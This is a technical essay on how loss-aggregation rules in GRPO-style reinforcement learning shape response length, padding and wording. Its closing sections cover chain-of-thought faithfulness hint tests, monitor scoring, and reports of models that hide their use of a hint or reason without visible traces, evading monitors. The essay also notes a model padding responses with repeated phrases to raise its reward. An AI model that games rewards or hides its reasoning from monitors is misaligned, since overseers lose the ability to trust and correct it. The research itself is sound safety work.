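DAPO adds a gradual penalty for responses that come close to the cap. Liu, Yin and colleagues, whose work on GSPO came up earlier, use a penalty of this type:

$$R_{\text{overlong}} = \min\left\{0,\; 0.3 \cdot \frac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{buffer}}) - L}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right\}$$

For their text models, the cap $L_{\max}$ is 32,768 tokens and the buffer $L_{\text{buffer}}$ is 4,096. Responses of up to 28,672 tokens receive no penalty, and each further 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.073. Since a correct answer is worth 1, another 1,000 tokens in the buffer increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 7.3 percentage points. Their vision-language model has a buffer of only 512 tokens, so another 100 tokens in its buffer must raise that chance by more than 5.9 points.

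The penalty applies to both correct and wrong responses, so it strengthens the sequence mean's bias toward short correct responses and counteracts its bias toward long wrong ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a length penalty much stronger than the formula suggests. In a group of four wrong responses, two of which lose 0.1 for length, the average reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two of the responses had been correct. A penalty of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. In any group where the answers are all wrong or all right, the size of the penalty cancels out, and the model learns only to stop sooner. On problems it never solves, this rewards giving up early. Dropping such groups, as DAPO does, avoids this.

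In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a medical model with 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the token mean and DAPO's gradual length penalty. The average response fell from about 1,428 tokens to 245, then recovered to 465. Two different starting points for the penalty led to nearly the same length, although one took more steps. The cancellation just described might explain the similar lengths, since their formula divides by the standard deviation, but they did not test this. Some of the short responses were poorly written and contained what looked like hallucinations.

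Adly and colleagues then switched to a reward that falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones, deliberately building in the same preferences that the sequence mean creates. Responses gradually became longer, and the model tended to raise its score by repeating phrases, so the team added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. This is indirect evidence that such preferences can produce padding when they are strong enough, although several other rewards were active in the same run.

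### Clipping whole responses

GRPO decides token by token whether clipping applies. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) decides once per response. The team behind Qwen's *GSPO* (2025) developed it because they saw long GRPO runs become unstable and collapse irreversibly. It compares the new and old probabilities of the whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{P_i^{\text{new}}}{P_i^{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

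GSPO's importance ratio is the geometric mean of the factors by which the token probabilities in a response have changed. If the ratio moves too far in the direction the update pushes it, the entire response drops out of the update. The exponent $1/L_i$ in the ratio also divides the gradient by the response's length, so GSPO already applies the sequence mean. NVIDIA's library does not allow GSPO with the token mean.

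Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias severe in GSPO but minor in GRPO because of the clipping. Their GSPO runs clip a wrong response once its average token probability has fallen by 0.2 percent, but a correct one only after a rise of 0.25 percent. More wrong responses than correct ones are therefore clipped, and the pull towards shorter responses dominates.

The replicator equation supports this reasoning. Suppose correct and wrong responses both have 500 tokens half of the time and 1,500 the other half. Under the sequence mean, the average length stays the same if the update includes all responses but falls if it includes only the correct ones, because short correct responses gain probability fastest. In that case, the average would rise only if correct responses were clearly longer than wrong ones.

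Their remedy, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO, February 2026), multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the division by length and amounts to constant normalization with GSPO's clipping. The table gives the average length in tokens on held-out problems and the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Rule | Length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
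| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

These gains are larger than the differences between aggregation rules in GRPO, especially the 17 points on AIME 2025. The lengths are also consistent with the argument, but the text experiments include no GRPO run, so they don't show that the bias is minor in GRPO. The support for that part of the claim comes from one vision-language model, whose responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. The paper also doesn't report how many correct and wrong responses the clipping removed.

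On six benchmarks with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6 percent, GRPO 44.0 and GSPO 43.6. LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of them. For one of those two, DynaMath, the paper lists a gain of 0.7 points over GSPO, but its scores show a loss of 1.3. Liu, Yin and colleagues also added harder maths problems, which stopped the collapse in length under GSPO. LUSPO still scored higher than GSPO, 45.9 to 43.6, so preventing the collapse can't be its only benefit.

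The width of the clipping range matters as well as its balance. Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* that the logarithm of a whole response's probability ratio is a sum with one term per token. The random spread of that sum grows with the square root of length, so a response four times as long has twice the spread, and a fixed limit drops long responses more often. GSPO divides the sum by length, which makes the spread shrink with the square root of length, so a fixed limit should drop short responses more often.

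Their method, Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO), uses a clipping limit that widens with the square root of response length, plus a correction for drift. They also measured the share of the weight surviving clipping that falls at different lengths than it would if clipping treated all lengths equally. This share was 26 percent for GSPO, 4 percent for FSPO, and 16 percent for RLOO, which they ran with a fixed limit on the undivided sum. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others.

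The comparison between RLOO and FSPO is more informative here because neither objective divides by length, and Mao and colleagues changed only the clipping. Responses under RLOO still grew to extreme lengths late in training, and much of the extra text was filler. Mao and colleagues suspect that clipping removed the penalty on long wrong answers. If they are right, clipping alone can make training favour long wrong responses, even with a neutral divisor. On Qwen3-8B-Base, FSPO reached 34.5 percent on AIME 2024 with shorter responses on average, while the other three methods reached 30.2 to 31.6 percent.

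### Dividing by the standard deviation

When the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation only changes how much each prompt counts. By the formulas given earlier, a prompt that the model solves 5 percent of the time counts 19 percent as much as one it solves half the time, and the division raises this to 44 percent.

The sequence mean can more than offset this for hard prompts, because they tend to produce long responses. If the hard prompt's responses have 8,000 tokens and the other prompt's have 2,000, dividing by length cuts the 44 percent to 11 percent. Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions, leaves the figure at 19 percent. So the original GRPO may give hard prompts less relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, even though dividing by the standard deviation raises it.

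NVIDIA warns that advantages can become very large when the standard deviation is small, and suggests limiting them to a range such as −5 to 5. But under GRPO's formula, no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in magnitude, so those limits have no effect in groups of up to 26. Limits of that size also don't prevent the greater danger, which is that a trivial difference in reward becomes as influential as a correct answer, as in the group of four wrong responses.

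### Length-weighted baselines

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2*, which announced a coding model in September 2026, reports that a length-weighted baseline makes training significantly more stable. The company has used this baseline since its earlier model SWE-1.6. Schwab says the baseline is meant to reduce variance. Hao and colleagues derived one such baseline, which is the share of a group's tokens that belong to correct responses.

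With a constant divisor and large groups, such a baseline doesn't change the training objective. In a small group, each response's own length affects its baseline. If one of 16 equally long responses doubles in length, its advantage shrinks by 6 percent, whether it is correct or wrong. The token mean's divisor causes the same small distortion. Here, computing each response's baseline from the other 15 responses avoids it.

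Under the sequence mean, however, the choice of baseline changes the goal. With the ordinary average reward as the baseline, there is in general no quantity at all that the expected update consistently climbs. Schwab shows that there is one if the baseline weights each reward by the inverse of the response's length. The update then raises

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R/L]}{\mathbb{E}[1/L]}$$

Weighting each response by the inverse of its length gives a success rate in which short responses count more. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and all have 400 tokens, so the weighted rate is 50 percent. If the wrong responses grow to 800 tokens, the weighted rate rises to 67 percent, although the model is still right half the time. If the correct ones grow instead, it falls to 33 percent. Cognition describes weighting by length, not by its inverse, so this formula is not the objective of SWE-2.

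### How large are these pulls?

The sequence mean's implicit length bias can be expressed as an explicit penalty. Multiplying the effective reward by the average length $\bar L$ puts it on the same scale as the reward. Near the average length, each extra token then lowers this scaled reward by $(1-b)/\bar L$ for a correct response and raises it by $b/\bar L$ for a wrong one. With a success rate of one half and an average length of 4,000 tokens, both changes are 0.125 per 1,000 tokens. By comparison, Liu, Yin and colleagues gave their text models a deliberate penalty of 0.073 per 1,000 tokens, which applies only near the cap.

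So the hidden pull on a single response can be as strong as a deliberate penalty. Its effect on the overall average is smaller because it shortens some responses and lengthens others, unless clipping removes one side. The published changes in average length are:

| Setting | Comparison | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length in GSPO, 7B | GSPO against LUSPO | 34% shorter |
| Dividing by length in GSPO, 30B | GSPO against LUSPO | 39% shorter |
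| Cap shared by three problems | Last 50 steps against first 50 | 27% shorter |
| Gradual overlong penalty | End of training against start | 67% shorter |

The GSPO rows compare two training runs, but the other rows compare one run with its starting point, so those rows also reflect anything else that changed during training.

Developers who want shorter responses can penalize cost directly in the reward. For SWE-2, Cognition uses the reward $R = S - \lambda_e C$, where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the attempt, and $\lambda_e$ is a penalty weight set separately for each effort level that users can choose. On a set of 100 coding tasks, the trained model averaged 53 steps at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at the maximum. Part of that range probably comes from the starting model, because Cognition tuned the weights to the trade-off between success and cost that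 this model already offered.

Length remained hard to control even with an explicit penalty on it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (late November 2026) reports that swings in length had often destabilized training. The company changed its algorithms to reduce these swings and could then train reliably on tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. The paper doesn't describe the change, so we can't tell whether aggregation played a part.

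### What the libraries compute

Most developers use a training library, and these libraries have different names for the same choice. The table lists the values for three libraries, according to NVIDIA, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* and Swift's *Loss Types*.

| Library | Option | Sequence mean | Token mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo RL | `token_level_loss` | `false` | `true` | – |
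| TorchRL | `aggregation` | `prompt_mean` | `token_mean` (default) | – |
| ms-swift | `loss_type` | `grpo` | `bnpo` or `dapo` | `dr_grpo` |

Two other popular libraries, verl and TRL, call the option `loss_agg_mode` and `loss_type` respectively. In ms-swift, `grpo` means the sequence mean, whereas TorchRL's GRPO loss uses the token mean by default. Readers therefore can't tell which rule a paper used if it reports only that it "used GRPO". TorchRL's `prompt_mean` is also misleadingly named, since it averages within each response, not over all responses to a prompt.

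The loss option may not account for all the scaling either. The *Algorithm Design* documentation for AsyncWebRL, another training system, describes dividing the advantage by a constant of 10 before passing it to the loss function.

A large batch rarely fits into memory, so the program splits it into *micro-batches*, often on several devices, and combines the results. If it takes a token mean within each micro-batch and then averages those means, it no longer computes the token mean of the whole batch. The table shows the effect on the four responses from the first example. Each cell gives a token's weight as a multiple of its weight under the true token mean.

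| Micro-batches | Correct, 200 | Correct, 600 | Wrong, 400 | Wrong, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 + 800 and 400 + 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 + 600 and 400 + 800 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 200 + 400 and 600 + 800 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| One response at a time | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.63 |

With one response per micro-batch, the result equals the sequence mean. Grouping responses of similar length, which programs often do to save computation, widens the gap in per-token penalty even further in this example. A token in the 800-token wrong response then gets 43 percent of the penalty of a token in the 400-token one, compared with 50 percent under the sequence mean.

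The opposite error can also occur, turning a sequence mean into a token mean. Suppose a program fills each micro-batch with about 8,000 tokens, so that one holds a single 8,000-token response and another holds eight 1,000-token responses. If the program takes the sequence mean within each micro-batch and then averages the two results, every token gets the same weight.

NVIDIA's library avoids both errors by first counting tokens and responses over the whole batch. It then divides each micro-batch's loss by the relevant total and adds up the results. Swift's `bnpo` option computes the token mean over the local batch, and its `dapo` option computes it over all devices. TorchRL averages over whatever data the developer passes to the loss function, so the result depends on the surrounding code. Adly and colleagues say that their token mean covered only the local batch and describe the resulting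 variation as slight. That is plausible when a local batch holds many responses, but not when it holds one or two.

A program with this mistake runs without crashing, and its loss curve looks normal. Lambert describes silent implementation errors like this as the hardest bugs in reinforcement learning for language models. Changing the number of devices or the micro-batch size between runs can also change the aggregation rule, so comparisons of these rules need to hold both fixed.

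### What to log

A single curve of average response length can't separate these causes. It helps to plot correct and wrong responses separately on a fixed set of prompts, and to log the share of responses that hit the length cap. Once most wrong responses reach the cap, their average length can't rise much further, even if the model would otherwise write longer ones.

Yang and colleagues recommend logging the share of groups in which accuracy rewards differ between responses. If this share falls while a length penalty is active, more groups are training the model only on length. When training clips whole responses, logging the share of clipped responses by length and correctness would directly test the explanations for LUSPO and FSPO.

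Adding up weight times advantage over all tokens, separately for responses with positive and negative advantages, shows whether wrong responses dominate the update. But it doesn't reveal an incentive to pad. In the four-response example, the sequence mean splits the weight evenly between right and wrong responses but still halves the penalty on the longest wrong response. The average penalty per token in the longest quarter of wrong responses, divided by that in the shortest quarter, can detect this if it is computed within each group after clipping, filtering and micro-batching. A ratio well below 1 means that long wrong responses are penalized much less per token, regardless of the settings in the configuration file. Loss values are a poor substitute, because in NVIDIA's library their scale changes with the aggregation setting.

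Schwab offers a more direct check, a statistic that estimates from fresh responses whether the expected update would raise or lower the success rate. Reusing the same responses for both halves of the calculation is unreliable. In the three-outcome example, where the true effect is negative, the resulting estimate is positive on average for every batch size from 2 to 49. The proper statistic needs a separate gradient for each response, which takes a lot of computation for a large model but is feasible as an occasional test, since He and colleagues computed 128 such gradients for a model with 7 billion parameters.

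Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make any given behavioural trait more common, focusing mainly on misaligned behaviour. Padding would be a convenient test case because the aggregation formulas already predict how strong the pressure towards it should be.

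## Can the rule change how the reasoning is written?

In principle, a rule can change how the reasoning is written even if the length stays the same, because the weight it gives each token determines the opening phrases, habits and kinds of failure that training strengthens. The formulas give fairly clear predictions about shared openings, garbled failures and the number of turns an agent takes. The evidence from real traces is much weaker, because the studies that measure legibility after reinforcement learning don't compare aggregation rules.

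### Openings that all responses share

Responses to the same problem often begin alike, for example with "Let's work through this step by step". If every response in a group has that opening, its tokens belong to correct and wrong responses at once, and a single update pushes them both up and down. In the earlier example of four responses, the sequence mean gives each token of a shared opening a net weight of

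$$0.00125 + 0.00042 - 0.00063 - 0.00031 = +0.00073$$

The token mean and the constant give all four responses the same weight per token, so the pushes on a stock phrase cancel exactly. Under the sequence mean, the phrase gets 1.75 times the push of the tokens that solved the problem in the 600-token response, even though it carries no information about which responses were right.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. The gradient on a shared opening is proportional to

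$$W = \sum_i \omega_i A_i$$

where the sum covers the responses that share the opening and $\omega_i$ is the weight per token. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so $W$ vanishes when the whole group shares the opening and all weights are equal. With weights of $1/L$ it generally doesn't. They focus on openings because a model writes from left to right, so a change in the first tokens affects everything after them. The result is a derivation, and they report no experiment on openings.

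Whether training encourages or discourages the phrase depends on the response lengths. If the correct and wrong responses in the example swapped lengths, the net weight would be −0.00073, and training would discourage the phrase.

However, a net push makes an opening more common only if it is stronger than the push on the alternatives, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the four responses use two openings, one brisk and one careful, and each opening leads to a correct answer half the time. The table gives the net weight per token, including under Balanced Aggregation, the fix that Huang and colleagues proposed.

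| Opening | Responses that use it | Sequence mean | Token mean, constant | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | Correct 200, wrong 800 | +0.00094 | 0 | +0.00021 |
| Careful | Correct 600, wrong 400 | −0.00021 | 0 | +0.00021 |
| Same opening in all four | All | +0.00073 | 0 | +0.00042 |

Under the sequence mean, the brisk opening becomes more likely and the careful one less likely, although they succeed equally often. This is the familiar bias toward short correct responses and long wrong ones, here affecting the choice of words. Balanced Aggregation doesn't cancel the push on a shared opening either, but it pushes both openings equally, so neither gains. The sum that Fontana and colleagues calculate therefore measures influence on an opening, and it creates an incentive to use one opening over another only when the sum differs between them.

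The effect also fades for phrases that the model almost always uses, because the gradient shrinks with the probability left to gain. At a probability of 99 percent, the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at 50 percent. For less common openings, clipping limits how much one batch can raise the probability. Once it has risen by about 20 percent, correct responses stop raising it, while wrong ones still lower it.

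### Garbled text in long failures

*DAPO* argues that the sequence mean lets gibberish and repetition survive in long failed responses. As evidence, it offers the entropy and length curves described earlier and the observation that overlong responses often contain such text. It gives no count of garbled responses under either rule and no readability score. Entropy is an indirect measure of garbling. The paper associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, but it also reports that a slow rise in entropy helps performance. Repetition may not raise entropy, since the next word in a loop is usually easy to predict.

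The arithmetic supports part of the argument. The sequence mean does penalise loops, but it penalises a very long loop barely more than a long one. Suppose a wrong response makes sense for 1,000 tokens and then repeats one phrase until it reaches 10,000. Under the sequence mean, the token that starts the loop gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a response of 1,000 tokens. The penalties on the repeats add up, because each one pushes against the same phrase, but their sum can't exceed the fixed total for the response. The loop accounts for 90 percent of that total, and would account for 95 percent if the response ran to 20,000 tokens. With a constant divisor, that extra length would more than double the total penalty on the loop.

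The argument that the token mean cleans up the text relies on the questionable assumption that garbled text mostly accompanies wrong answers. A response can contain a garbled passage and still reach the right answer, and then every rule reinforces that passage along with the rest. If the response is longer than average, the token mean reinforces the passage more strongly than the sequence mean does. Switching to the token mean should therefore clean up the text only if long garbled responses fail more often than long clean ones. That is plausible for gibberish but less obvious for odd wording that the model can still use.

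Under the sequence mean, a long trace also weakens training on the final answer, the part most users read. In the four-response example, each answer token in the 800-token response gets a quarter of the weight of an answer token in the 200-token response.

A model that writes a long, rambling response and omits the required answer format would thus get only a weak correction. Liu and colleagues found more unformatted responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero than from its base model. R1-Zero's unformatted responses averaged 7,870 characters, about 1.6 times the length of its correct ones. This fits the dilution argument, but a long response also gives a model more chances to stop following its instructions, and there is no R1-Zero trained with another rule for comparison.

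### Turns as the unit of averaging

An agent that browses the web or edits files works in turns, and each turn usually contains some reasoning and an action. The training program can average the loss over tokens, turns or whole episodes, and this choice affects how the agent divides its work.

AsyncWebRL stores each turn of an episode as a separate row of data. Its documentation describes a standard loss that adds up the token losses in an episode and divides by the number of turns. Failed episodes average 12.5 turns and successful ones 5.1, so a token in a typical failure gets about 2.4 times less weight than a token in a typical success. According to the documentation, this weakens the penalty for long failures and makes episodes longer, so the system divides by a constant of 10 instead. The longer failures aren't proof that the divisor lengthens episodes, since an agent that can't finish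 a task may simply keep trying.

By the documentation's formula, the standard divisor gives each episode a total weight equal to its average number of tokens per turn, so an episode with wordy turns counts for more. The documentation also describes the divisor as giving every episode the same total weight, which contradicts the formula. Under the formula, taking more turns reduces the penalty per token, but writing more in each turn doesn't.

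Other ways of averaging have different effects. Suppose a failed episode has 1,200 tokens, which the agent could write as 2 turns of 600 or 12 turns of 100. The last column shows the penalty per token with 12 turns divided by the penalty per token with 2, assuming the batch is large enough that one episode hardly changes the total number of rows.

| Rule | 2 turns | 12 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
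| Sequence mean over the whole episode | 1/1,200 | 1/1,200 | 1 |
| Sum over tokens, divided by the number of turns | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.17 |
| Sequence mean over rows, one row per turn | 1/600 | 1/100 | 6 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the number of turns favours failures with many short turns. Treating each turn as a separate response favours failures with a few long turns. Anyone who applies an ordinary sequence mean to data stored turn by turn is using this second rule, perhaps without meaning to. Both preferences reverse for successful episodes. The agent's log would contain the same amount of reasoning spread over a different number of actions, but the table shows only the direction of the incentive, not its effect on a trained agent.

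### What does the added length consist of?

Extra text can be useful checking or mere repetition, and an aggregation rule can distinguish between them only through the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of repetition. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, is asked which way a figure skater faces if she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. It works out that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees, which means east. It then rechecks whether right means clockwise, repeats the division and reconsiders whether the remainder is 90 or 270 degrees. One of the repeated checks introduces an error, putting 180 degrees at west and 270 at south. The model never gives a final answer in the required format.

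The other model in the example takes the same steps, checks the direction once and answers "east". Its training used GR³, a method that multiplies the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, L/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length in the group. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct response of average length earns 0.75 and one of twice that length earns 0.60. The table gives accuracy in percent and average length in tokens for models of this size.

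| Model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 length | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.9 | 5,399 | 30.0 | 16,531 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 7,138 | 39.6 | 13,054 |
| GR³ | 89.3 | 2,214 | 45.2 | 8,381 |

On MATH500, GRPO lengthened responses by 32 percent, and the GR³ model was more accurate with less than a third as much text. Much of the GRPO model's text was therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer. But these results don't show that the sequence mean caused the repetition. The GRPO objective that Li, Lou and colleagues give doesn't divide by response length, so if their code matches it, the loops appeared without the sequence mean's incentive. The skater traces are also a single pair, chosen to illustrate the method.

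The same paper also shows that a short trace can be hard to follow. Under a different length penalty, a model answered a question about rotating a complex number with one line of incorrect algebra, and a reader would struggle to tell where the answer came from.

*DAPO* gives an example of a useful check. A model counting the residents of a town who own all four of certain items got 54.75, wrote that the number must be whole, and tried another approach. Checking and backtracking were almost absent early in that training and became common later. DAPO uses the token mean, so these behaviors can develop without dividing each response's loss by its length.

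It is harder to say how often such checks help. Liu and colleagues found self-reflection phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" in responses from R1-Zero's base model, before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection was more common in R1-Zero's responses. For each question where it appeared in at least one of eight R1-Zero responses, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

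That finding undermines the idea that a longer, more reflective trace must be better. It doesn't show that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mainly when a solution is already going badly, which would lower the average accuracy of reflective traces even if reflection helps. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether reflection helps during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

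### Has anyone measured legibility under different rules?

Several studies document traces that became hard to read after training on outcomes, but none of them compares aggregation rules. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, review many of the known cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing languages made its traces more readable but lowered its performance. An evaluation of GPT-5 turned up fragments such as "Ear illusions" in its reasoning. In a 2025 experiment by Jose, removing illegible passages from traces considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the model was using them. (Deleting part of a trace also leaves the model with an unusual text to continue, which could do some of the damage.)

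Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is the average, over prompts $x$, of how badly the model's probabilities $\pi$ predict the reasoning and answers that humans would write. They prove that training on outcomes alone puts no upper limit on this quantity, whereas supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given examples, does. The reward depends only on the answer, so the wording of the trace can change freely as long as the answer stays right. The proof covers any series of models whose expected reward never falls, so it gives no basis for distinguishing between aggregation rules, and an unbiased rule doesn't protect against drift.

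Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that readable traces may reduce performance. Their definition of drift makes this result weaker than it sounds. Humans make mistakes, so a model that almost never gives a wrong answer predicts human writing badly and has a very high drift score, even if every sentence it writes is clear. They acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. Their experiments are more informative about wording. When a task was too new for the model to rely on reasoning it could already do, the model's language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning.

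Traces can also become less informative without becoming strange. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a verifier can learn from a trace about how the model reached its answer. This score fell on 17 tasks after training on outcomes, and where it reached zero, the traces had become too vague for the verifier to use. The proposed explanation is that models can solve many of these tasks without writing out any reasoning, so training can improve accuracy while doing little to shape the trace.

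Length is a poor guide to a trace's usefulness. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 models. They gave weaker models progressively longer openings of each trace, up to the whole text, and measured how often those models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B had the least repetition of the 12, but its traces ranked 11th in helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked 11th for repetition and first for helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking stayed broadly similar after an adjustment for length, with a correlation of 0.73, so length alone doesn't explain why some traces were more helpful.

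Text that looks like padding may therefore come with steps that a weaker reader needs, and a rule that removes the padding could also remove those steps. But the 12 models differ in size, data and training method, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one setting. It also used only problems that all the large models answered correctly, which excludes the wrong responses, where the evidence that aggregation affects length is strongest.

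The sequence mean could plausibly steer language drift, because it favours wording that takes fewer tokens, such as symbols or clipped grammar, among correct responses and wordiness among wrong ones. Testing this would require training the same starting model on the same data under different rules, then grading the legibility of correct and wrong responses separately. The legibility grade of Emmons and colleagues doesn't penalise wordiness, so the test would need a separate measure of repetition. It would also need several runs per rule. Sullivan and Koller found that runs with the same starting model and data developed different language habits, so a difference between two single runs might not come from the rule.

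## What does this mean for monitoring and faithfulness?

No published study appears to have varied the aggregation rule and then measured faithfulness or monitorability. Any claim that the rule affects either therefore rests on studies that changed the length of reasoning in other ways. Those studies disagree, partly because they define faithfulness differently. Most of them also applied length pressure to correct responses or to all responses, whereas the better evidence about aggregation concerns wrong ones.

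*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) comes closest to testing whether dividing the loss by response length affects faithfulness. It compares training with and without that division and includes a faithfulness test. But every model trained for that test had an explicit length penalty, and the paper gives no faithfulness score for a model trained without the division.

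### The hint test

Most of these studies use some form of the hint test, which turns the earlier example of a professor's remark into an experiment. A model answers the same question with and without a remark that, say, a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If it answers D only with the remark, a faithful trace should acknowledge the influence. Arora and Zanette define the score as

$$\text{faithfulness} = P(\text{the trace acknowledges the hint} \mid a_u \neq h,\; a_h = h)$$

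where $h$ is the hinted answer, $a_u$ the model's answer without the hint and $a_h$ its answer with it. Models choose answers partly at random, so some of these switches would have happened anyway. The score can also rest on few cases. If a hint changes 10 percent of 5,000 answers, only 500 traces count.

Researchers differ on what counts as acknowledging the hint. The table shows how two common definitions classify four invented traces, all of which end in answer D.

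| Trace | Keyword match ("Stanford", "professor") | Judge asks whether the answer depends on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses D because the professor does | Faithful | Faithful |
| Notes the professor's view, promises to work independently, then derives D | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Defers to "the expert", with neither keyword | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Derives D and never mentions the remark | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

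*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a language model as the judge because keyword matching can mislead. It also argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. If so, even the last row would not always indicate a failure.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found a spread of 50 percentage points in faithfulness scores across 12 open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, and the newer DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9 percent. Given this variation, we would learn little about aggregation rules by comparing two models trained with different ones, unless both models had the same starting point.

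### The monitor score

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of influenced answers it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of uninfluenced answers it doesn't flag). They call the product g-mean². A monitor that flags every trace scores zero, even though it catches every influenced answer.

Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, so the calculation works with frequencies. Let $p_1$ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share that give it anyway. At least $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the hinted answers are then due to the hint, and a monitor that flags this fraction gets full marks for true positives:

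$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{f\,p_1}{p_1-p_0}\right)\sqrt{n_0\,n_1}$$

Here $f$ is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The monitor leaves a share $n_0$ of traces unflagged when there was no hint, and a share $n_1$ when there was a hint but the model gave a different answer.

Suppose a hint raises the share of answer D from 20 to 60 percent, so at least two thirds of the D answers are due to the hint. A monitor that flags half of all the D answers then has a true positive rate of 0.75 (one half divided by two thirds). If it also correctly leaves unflagged 95 percent of the traces without a hint and 85 percent of the traces in which the model did not follow the hint, its score is 0.67.

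A monitor that flipped a coin for each trace would score 0.375 in this example, and 0.25 if the model never chose D without the hint. Scores around 0.3 are therefore poor. The formula also measures only whether the monitor flagged enough answers, not whether it flagged the right ones.

### Does longer reasoning make a model easier to monitor?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) presents 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards.

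The finding about length mostly concerns reasoning effort, a setting that users choose when they run a finished model. At high effort, the model writes more because it does more work on the problem. An aggregation rule changes what the model learns to write, and the extra text may be padding. The finding applies to this text only if it resembles what the model writes at higher effort.

OpenAI warns that limiting reasoning length gives models an incentive to reason less. It also found a partial remedy for short traces, which is to ask the model afterwards whether it used the hint and let the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. This made monitoring easier, especially at low reasoning effort.

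More recent evidence about frontier models is less reassuring. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra to be substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models, and that another researcher found Astra can solve complex problems with no written reasoning. If a model can do that, even a long trace may omit the decisive steps.

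Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation that never appears as text. They raised the number of passes from four to eight in two small models. In one test, the prompt contained a user's guess at the answer to a logic puzzle and told the model to hide any use of it. The smaller model's monitorability fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent, although its average response grew slightly, from 10,276 to 10,592 tokens. (This score counts missed influence but not false alarms.)

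A trace can therefore become much less informative without becoming shorter. Wang and colleagues also compared changes in length with changes in monitorability across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction, and found a correlation of 0.25, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a link, because with only 32 pairs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.55. The test was also limited by how little length changed, with the larger model averaging 3,489 tokens before and 3,459 after.

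### What happens to monitorability during GRPO training?

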